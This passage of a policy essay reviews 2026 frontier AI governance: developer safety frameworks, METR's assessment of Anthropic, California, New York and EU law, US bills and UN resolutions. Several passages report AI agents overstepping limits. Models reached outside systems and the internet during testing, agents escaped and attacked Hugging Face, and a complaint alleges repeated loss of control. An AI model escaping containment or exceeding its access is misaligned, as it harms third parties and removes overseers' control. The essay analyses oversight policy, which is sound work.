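METR also carried out a much deeper study. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, benchmarks and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined measure of test scores 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding nineteen months (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

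These numbers do not establish whether the rate had doubled. Cotra, a METR employee who had no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A reader who gave more weight to the lower estimates could conclude the opposite. METR had stronger evidence, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other developers.

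On 10 November Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A week earlier it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

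A forecast was the right basis for an early warning, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders find a forecast even harder to check than a measurement, especially when the company keeps the evidence confidential.

#### What followed

Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for more security, monitoring and reporting. Anthropic plans to:

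- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems;
- test systematically whether its models have dangerous tendencies;
- find weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than the participants in its bug bounty programmes;
- publish its progress, with review by at least one independent outsider.

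Anthropic had begun some of this work before it declared the threshold met. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached its goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong case that its models could not be used or stolen to cause a catastrophe, even by attackers backed by leading states or by malicious insiders, including its own chief executive. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic therefore published a safety standard for this threshold and announced that it had reached the threshold, but had no obligation to meet the standard or stop. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

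The company took one further step on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy allowed the pause but did not require it. The pause also only partly addresses this threshold, because the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic uses internally, and its researchers can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

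### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work in August and again in September. The August pause affected its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was isolating its research systems more tightly and rewriting its safety rules.

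"Critical" is the higher of two levels in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The company would halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so a pause was consistent with the framework. But a threshold is supposed to ensure that safeguards are in place before an accident, and in this case the model had already reached outside systems.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's new controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use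 and then to release.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop a major project without an international agreement, at least for a short time. They were also more than symbolic, since OpenAI interrupted work on its best models while competitors continued. However, OpenAI decided what counted as a sufficient repair and when to resume without needing outside approval.

### The argument for leaving limits to developers

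The best argument for company policies as a substitute for red lines is that developers have the necessary information. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic and access to confidential data to estimate how fast the company's research was accelerating, and it still reported wide uncertainty. A regulator without that access could hardly apply a threshold based on that rate, and diplomats would struggle to write one.

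Companies can also act and revise their rules faster than governments. OpenAI paused and resumed training within eleven days, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention had not entered into force eighteen months after it opened for signature. An ambiguity in a treaty might remain for years, but Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording could refer either to the pace of AI progress or to researchers' productivity.

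Expertise and flexibility are good reasons to involve developers in writing the rules, but weaker reasons to let them decide when the rules apply to them. A government could keep both advantages without giving companies the final decision. It could require a developer to share its data and to stop when an independent body finds that it has crossed a line. It could also set the prohibition in law and let technical experts update the tests.

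#### The company judges its own case

A developer that sets a threshold also has a financial interest in the result, and this conflict is unusually clear for the acceleration threshold. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warned investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. Crossing the threshold, which Anthropic's safety policy treats as a danger, would therefore also be a sign that its business plan is working.

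Defenders of the policies can point to outside review, which has led to real criticism. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Since April, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic has also had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers and to request reviews itself. Mowshowitz notes, though, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

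The terms of these reviews have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR was free to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing evidence. These reviews are better than self-assessment but still far from inspection, because Anthropic agreed to the access voluntarily and METR could not order it to do anything.

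Evaluators without such access have a harder task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of publicly available models, reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Unlike a contract evaluator, a legislature can compel disclosure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

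#### The company can rewrite the line

Developers reply that they have to revise their policies because knowledge about the risks keeps changing, and that they do so openly. Anthropic publishes its old versions and marks the differences. A threshold that measures the wrong thing would be worth correcting even if the change looked like a retreat.

The timing of some changes is still a concern. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained its promise to pause. The company gave a different reason for the change, and the timing does not prove that it was trying to avoid a pause. But outsiders cannot rely on a limit that a developer may change just as its models approach it. They would have more reason to trust a policy that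 the developer could loosen only after a long delay or with an outside body's consent.

#### No rival is bound

A company's policy applies only to that company, so if a careful developer stopped, a competitor could still build the same dangerous model. Anthropic accepts this objection and used it to justify its 2026 revision. It tries to influence other developers by setting an example, working through industry groups and arguing for public rules. Its example has had some effect, since other developers adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

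But the same competition weakens the policies. As a company grows more afraid of losing ground, it has more reason to add a competitor clause, and each clause makes it harder for other companies to promise restraint. Conditional promises could reverse this if several companies agreed to stop on the same terms and could check one another's compliance.

### In place of state rules, or on the way to them

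Developers have different aims for their policies. Anthropic presents its framework as a stage toward regulation. It writes in the policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to prove their systems safe and whether the proof was adequate. It adds that if this took the form of national regulation, countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise sets out principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as steps toward them.

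That position does not commit the company to supporting every proposed law. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) points out that Anthropic publicly opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed a much weaker one, SB 53. A developer can sincerely favour regulation and still prefer rules close to its existing practices.

OpenAI's position is more mixed. It says it will build voluntary standards with other leading developers "with or without government support", but it also promises to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In May 2026 it published a separate framework that explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. According to OpenAI (2026), its voluntary framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including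 where its practices go beyond the law.

Meta has come closer to offering its own policy in place of government rules. It published a framework in February 2025, but in July it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI law. Meta may have had sound objections to the code, but its refusal left its own framework, which it can change, as the main statement of the risks it would accept.

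## Laws that codify developers' thresholds

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California, New York and Illinois have now enacted frontier AI laws built around safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Since August 2026, the European Union has also been able to fine developers under comparable rules. These laws give company policies legal force, but they mostly leave developers to decide how much risk is too much and do not set a common red line.

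### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

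The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

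The definition makes an exception for information that the public can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot cite a competitor's dangerous model to argue that its own falls outside the definition. This is stricter than Meta's framework, where the word "uniquely" allows that argument.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, protection against theft and the dangers of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds themselves. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its July 2025 analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". A company could therefore comply even if it set its biological threshold so high that no model would reach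 it for years.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot see the summaries sent to the office, but they give officials some information about models that a company uses but does not sell.

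Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report, publishes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

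The state also has few ways to find out about a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030, but they removed this and other provisions to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

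#### The attack on Hugging Face

A serious incident exposed a gap in SB 53 within seven months of the law taking effect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

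The definition of an incident makes that outcome unsurprising. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can count without injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A large, coordinated break-in that hurts nobody can therefore go unreported, even though it may be the best warning the state will get.

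California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations, but they suggest that officials learned much of what they know from an investigation after the harm rather than from reports under SB 53.

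### The deployment ban that New York removed

New York's legislature originally went further than California's. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that would pose "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), confirms that the amended law omits this ban.

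| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety plan | The developer's own protocol, in place before release | The developer's own published framework |
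| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban was not quite a red line, because the word "unreasonable" allows a model's benefits to be weighed against its risks. But it would have applied to every large developer, even one whose own framework allowed the release. It is less clear who would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a ban on releasing models that the developer itself judged too dangerous, but the words Cooley quotes don't leave that judgment to the developer alone, and a court could have reached its own view.

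Industry lobbyists pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to remove the ban, and she agreed, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening offer to legislators copied SB 53 almost word for word. The legislators secured some stricter terms, including a reporting deadline much shorter than California's 15 days. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

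New York also dropped a requirement for an annual independent audit. Cooley places the requirement in the original Act, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in the bill as introduced, so legislators may have dropped it before the June vote. Either way, the final New York and California laws require companies to describe their safety work but do not require anyone independent to check it.

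### The European Union's code of practice

Besides banning certain uses of AI, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It does not say how much risk is acceptable. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

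The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines its own tiers, which must be based on measurable capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

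The developer then writes acceptance criteria, which state the conditions under which it will accept the risk at each tier. For example, it might accept a model that helps trained biologists if ordinary filters are in place, but accept one that helps novices only if expert testers repeatedly fail to get past the filters. The criteria must include a safety margin, since tests can miss an ability and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, and if necessary keep the model off the market or withdraw it.

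The developer chooses the tiers and the criteria, much as it does under the Seoul commitments, but here it has to defend them to the Commission. It submits its framework and, normally by the time each model is released, a report explaining why the model's remaining risk is acceptable.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer joined. Signatories do not always have to publish their frameworks, and when they must, a summary is enough. Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, but as a signatory it may have had to write one for the Commission. The AI Act still applies to Meta, so it must prove that it complies in another way.

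The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model and require safeguards. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The code is voluntary, so fines apply to breaches of the Act. They can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

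### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer has set its biological threshold at the point where a model can significantly help novices make a known pathogen. In its framework, the developer promises that any model at that level will have filters that expert testers cannot defeat. It now wants to release a new model that has reached the threshold, even though the testers still get past the filters about once a week.

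In California, reaching the threshold is not a reportable incident, because nobody has been hurt. The company must follow its framework, so releasing the model with weak filters would be a violation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company could first rewrite the framework to accept weaker filters. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so the public might see the new standard only after the model was on sale. The company would still have to summarise its tests at release, and it could not lie about them.

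New York's law will have much the same effect from January 2027. Hochul removed the original bill's ban, whose main practical value was that it would have let the state argue that the release created an unreasonable risk even if the company had rewritten its framework.

In the EU, the company would have to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable, with a safety margin, and explain that conclusion to the Commission. Weekly failures would make the conclusion difficult to support. If the company loosened its criteria to get the result it wanted, the Commission could challenge the new criteria, test the model and order it off the European market, though the company could still sell it elsewhere.

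A competitor that had set its threshold at help in designing new pathogens could release an equally dangerous model. California would require the competitor to publish its assessment, but the competitor's own framework would not prevent the release. An international red line, by contrast, would apply to both companies.

### The federal government and the states

For most of this period, the federal government put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into replacing them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that a Senate committee tied the moratorium to broadband funding, so states would have to comply to get the money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July.

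President Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and on cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

Attitudes began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) finds the change most noticeable among Trump administration officials. In Congress, representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules for frontier developers with a broad override of state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could displace three state laws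 on frontier AI. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the override.

The draft clearly improved on the state laws in one respect. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. That would have made it easier to bring incidents like the Hugging Face attack within the reporting rules, although the draft left out deception by models.

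In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, said it would take precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving the use of AI to the states. A similar Senate draft in September would have given the government power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of these proposals had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee and were all still awaiting a vote, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

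By 4 December 2026 the terms had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a model. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Power to block a model | Who would test models | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Trahan | Yes | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards |
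| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Yes, because release would require approval | Independent verification organisations | Conditions attached to a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Yes, with emergency powers almost at once | Government evaluators inside companies | Set by the government |

SAFE would come closest to a red line because it would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the danger behind the threshold that Anthropic announced it had met in November. But Congress would leave the decision to draw such a line to an agency, and a later administration could leave the power unused. SAFE would also make developers liable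 for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

None of these proposals is law. SAFE has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which should improve the bills' chances, but the president could veto them. He still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

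### How much codification adds

A legal duty for developers to keep their safety commitments is worth having. The Future of Life Institute had to rely on Anthropic's own survey response to judge whether the company was following its framework. In California, a company that gives a materially misleading account of its compliance now risks a penalty, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. California's law also covers companies that made no commitments at the Seoul summit, and it gives some protection to employees who report a breach.

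Supporters of this approach have a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, argues that governments risk entrenching bad policy if they write rules too early and leaving people exposed if they write them too late. Requiring companies to disclose what they know produces evidence for better rules. The American Enterprise Institute likewise regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Both arguments leave room for the law to go further, and the Carnegie guide states that SB 53 should not be the last step.

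The evidence from 2026 on the duty to comply is less encouraging. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law allows that kind of change as long as the developer publishes and justifies it, which Anthropic did. The duty may even discourage firm promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a specific commitment but faces little risk of a fine over a vague one. Developers can also keep their legal and voluntary frameworks separate, as OpenAI does. A court might decide that the duty covers both, so breaking a voluntary commitment could still carry legal risk.

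California's own government now considers the approach too weak. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organisations to assess models, which the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the country. Two months later, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It also recommended that the state have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency and to cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors. If adopted, these recommendations would take the choice of threshold away from the company.

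Existing laws have produced more agreement on documentation than on risk limits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. But California and the EU have not adopted a common maximum for biological risk or any other danger, so their regulators could read the same company's framework and still disagree about whether its model should be on sale.

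One jurisdiction's law also cannot protect its residents from every foreign model. SB 53's definitions don't require a developer to be based in California, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) suggests that SB 53, unlike New York's law, may apply outside its state. But California's Attorney General would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff, property or customers in the state. The EU's rules cover foreign developers that offer models in the EU, so a developer can avoid them by staying out of that market. If it releases a model's weights elsewhere, people can still copy them across borders.

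The laws also contain exceptions for governments. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Closing these gaps would require governments to accept limits on themselves.

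## Why UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and 2025 contain no red lines

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted four texts on civilian AI. None forbids a particular system, use or behaviour, although in the first the Assembly asks governments and companies to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The Assembly cannot legislate for its members, but it could have named some red lines and invited states to negotiate a treaty on them. The organisers of the Global Call later proposed this as one of two outcomes for the end of 2026. Nothing in the surviving drafts suggests that any government tried this, and the drafts show that governments were reluctant to commit even to negotiating a general declaration on AI.

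Governments adopted all four texts before the Global Call, so they were not rejecting the campaign. Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing had already proposed a list of red lines, but only in the same month as the first resolution.

### The four texts

| Text | Led by | Adoption | Subject | Strongest verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, 21 March 2024 | United States | Without a vote | Safe AI for sustainable development | Calls on states and others to refrain from or cease certain uses |
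| Resolution 78/311, 1 July 2024 | China | Without a vote | Helping developing countries build AI capacity | Calls on states to cooperate |
| Global Digital Compact, 22 September 2024 | All members, with Sweden and Zambia leading the talks | Without a vote, as an annex to the Pact for the Future | Digital cooperation, including AI | Commits states to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025 | President of the General Assembly, after talks led by Costa Rica and Spain | Without a vote | Rules for the panel and the dialogue | Establishes the two bodies |

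All four resolutions cover only non-military AI. The United States and China each led one. UN News (2024) counted more than 120 co-sponsors for the American resolution, and Radio Moldova names China among them. The Chinese resolution passed three months later with American support.

Governments agreed in the Compact to create two new UN bodies for AI. CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* shows that the first draft had already proposed both: a scientific panel to assess risks and opportunities, and an annual dialogue on governance. Governments left the details for later, and negotiators spent the first half of 2025 working them out.

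The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI forty members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs when they see fit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. The only people for whom the resolution uses the verb "requires" are candidates for the panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest.

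### The nearest thing to a prohibition

One passage of resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, comes close to a prohibition. The Assembly called on all states and other stakeholders to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems "that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", as quoted by IISD, a sustainable development think tank. The request also covers systems that pose "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of their rights.

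ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a joint statement by civil society groups, strongly commends this language. The groups had good reason to welcome it, because the passage addresses companies as well as governments, and the word "cease" covers systems already in use.

The resolution's wording is still far from a red line. A ban on live facial recognition in crowds would prohibit police from scanning the faces of everyone at a demonstration. Under the resolution, the police could reply that their system is not "impossible" to operate lawfully, because the same cameras could find a missing child under a court order. Most general-purpose AI would pass that test, since the same model can serve lawful and unlawful ends.

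The test of "undue risks" is broader, but it implies that some risks are acceptable, so a government can judge that a system's benefits outweigh the harm. The word "unreasonable" in New York's original bill allowed the same judgement, but a court could have decided what it meant. The Assembly named nobody to decide which risks are undue and attached no consequence to a breach.

The passage also restricts only the use of AI. A developer that trains a model able to help design a pathogen has not yet used it to violate anyone's rights, and a model copying itself without permission may not count as "use". The passage therefore does not cover most of the severe risks that ministers described at Seoul two months later, at least until those risks cause harm.

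Finally, the resolution is non-binding, as SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* points out. The passage mostly restates duties that already bind states under the human rights treaties they have joined. Its main novelty is that it extends the same request to companies.

### What the drafts show

The negotiators published most of their drafts of resolution 79/325. The earliest, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), appeared on 28 February and already specified "non-binding outputs" for the Dialogue. It gave the panel a stronger role than the final text does, with responsibility for horizon scanning and for issuing "early warnings" about rapidly evolving technologies.

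The first full draft followed in March, and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced it clause by clause with comments. Under this draft, the panel would have assessed AI's capabilities as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts. The ICC wanted the panel to summarise existing research without conducting its own, and the final text includes that limit. The ICC also supported non-binding outcomes for the Dialogue, so that participants could exchange good practices "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text".

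In May, the first revision added a "Plenary on AI", which would have elected half of the committee that appointed the panel's members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. As a standing body of states, the Plenary might later have taken on negotiations about AI rules, but the second revision no longer included it.

The most revealing changes are in paragraph 8, which sets out what the talks should lead to:

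| Version | What paragraph 8 provided for |
|---|---|
| Second revision | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision | Consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before the review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | Intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration, as an input to the review |
| Final text, 26 August 2025 | Consultations to agree on "common understandings", as an input to the review |

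The third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) offered the best opportunity for red lines, through a resolution on AI governance. The resolution could have named some red lines and met the Global Call's modest standard in substance, but it would probably have missed the Call's deadline because it was to take account of the 2027 Dialogue.

Later drafts narrowed this opening. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the main substantive change in that revision was the switch from a resolution to a declaration. Chan Valverde (2025), the Costa Rican ambassador who led the talks with a Spanish colleague, sent that version to delegations under a silence procedure, which meant it would count as agreed unless someone objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The text changed again before the Assembly adopted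 it, so at least one delegation presumably objected. The final version replaced negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration. The published drafts do not show who asked for these changes.

The elements paper, the March draft and the last three revisions contain no red-line wording, and no known record shows that a government proposed any. A delegation could have raised the idea in a closed meeting, either then or during the talks on the two 2024 resolutions, since informal consultations at the UN leave no official minutes. But judging by what happened to paragraph 8, such a proposal would probably have failed. Governments that would not promise to negotiate a declaration, even with its contents still open, were unlikely to accept a list of prohibitions.

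### Testing the explanations

#### Consensus

The most common explanation is that the Assembly adopted all four texts by consensus, which favours whatever the most reluctant government can accept. However, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, note that the Assembly's decisions do not require consensus, and it has passed three resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons by vote, over the objections of a few states. Sponsors of a non-binding text still want unanimity because the text can carry only political weight.

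Resolution 78/265 included the request to "refrain from or cease" even though it was adopted by consensus. The need for consensus may explain the qualifiers "impossible" and "undue" better than it explains the absence of red lines.

#### The exclusion of military AI

Limiting the resolutions to civilian AI excluded two of the most widely discussed red lines, on autonomous weapons and on control of nuclear arms. The limit became stricter over successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). In the second revision, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact. In the third it described the resolution, and by the fourth it also restricted the activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

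Most of the campaigners' examples, however, are civilian. Excluding military AI reduced the number of possible red lines, but it would not have prevented a ban on social scoring, on chatbots that help people make biological weapons or on commercial models that replicate themselves. The exclusion therefore does not explain why the resolutions contain no red lines.

#### Development and access

The texts give more support to the explanation that development took priority. Even the American resolution has "sustainable development" in its title. In the second revision of 79/325, the Dialogue's agenda mentioned "capacity gaps". By the third, negotiators had expanded that item to cover access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills in developing countries, and had added another on open-source software and open AI models. No comparable item on prohibited uses appeared.

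Many governments see development as the main issue in AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warns that most developing countries lack the means to build, govern or benefit from AI and risk depending on foreign systems. A government in that position may reasonably see little reason to use its limited influence to restrain models that only a few other countries can build.

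Still, access to AI and prohibitions on it are compatible in principle. A country can want cheap computing power for its hospitals and also want every AI system to refuse to help with nerve gas. The two goals conflict more directly over open models, since developers cannot recall them after release. But for the most part, development issues took up the agenda without giving anyone a reason to oppose red lines.

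#### A panel that may not prescribe

The panel's mandate cannot explain the absence of red lines from texts that governments wrote before the panel existed. But it has limited what has happened since, because the panel can report that a danger is severe but cannot recommend that governments ban its cause. The word "non-prescriptive" was not in the elements paper or the March draft, but it appears in the second revision and every later version.

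The UN's climate panel works under almost the same restriction, yet governments used its evidence to agree on temperature limits in the Paris Agreement of 2015. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel for AI, but the political process has so far consisted of a two-day discussion.

#### Great-power objections

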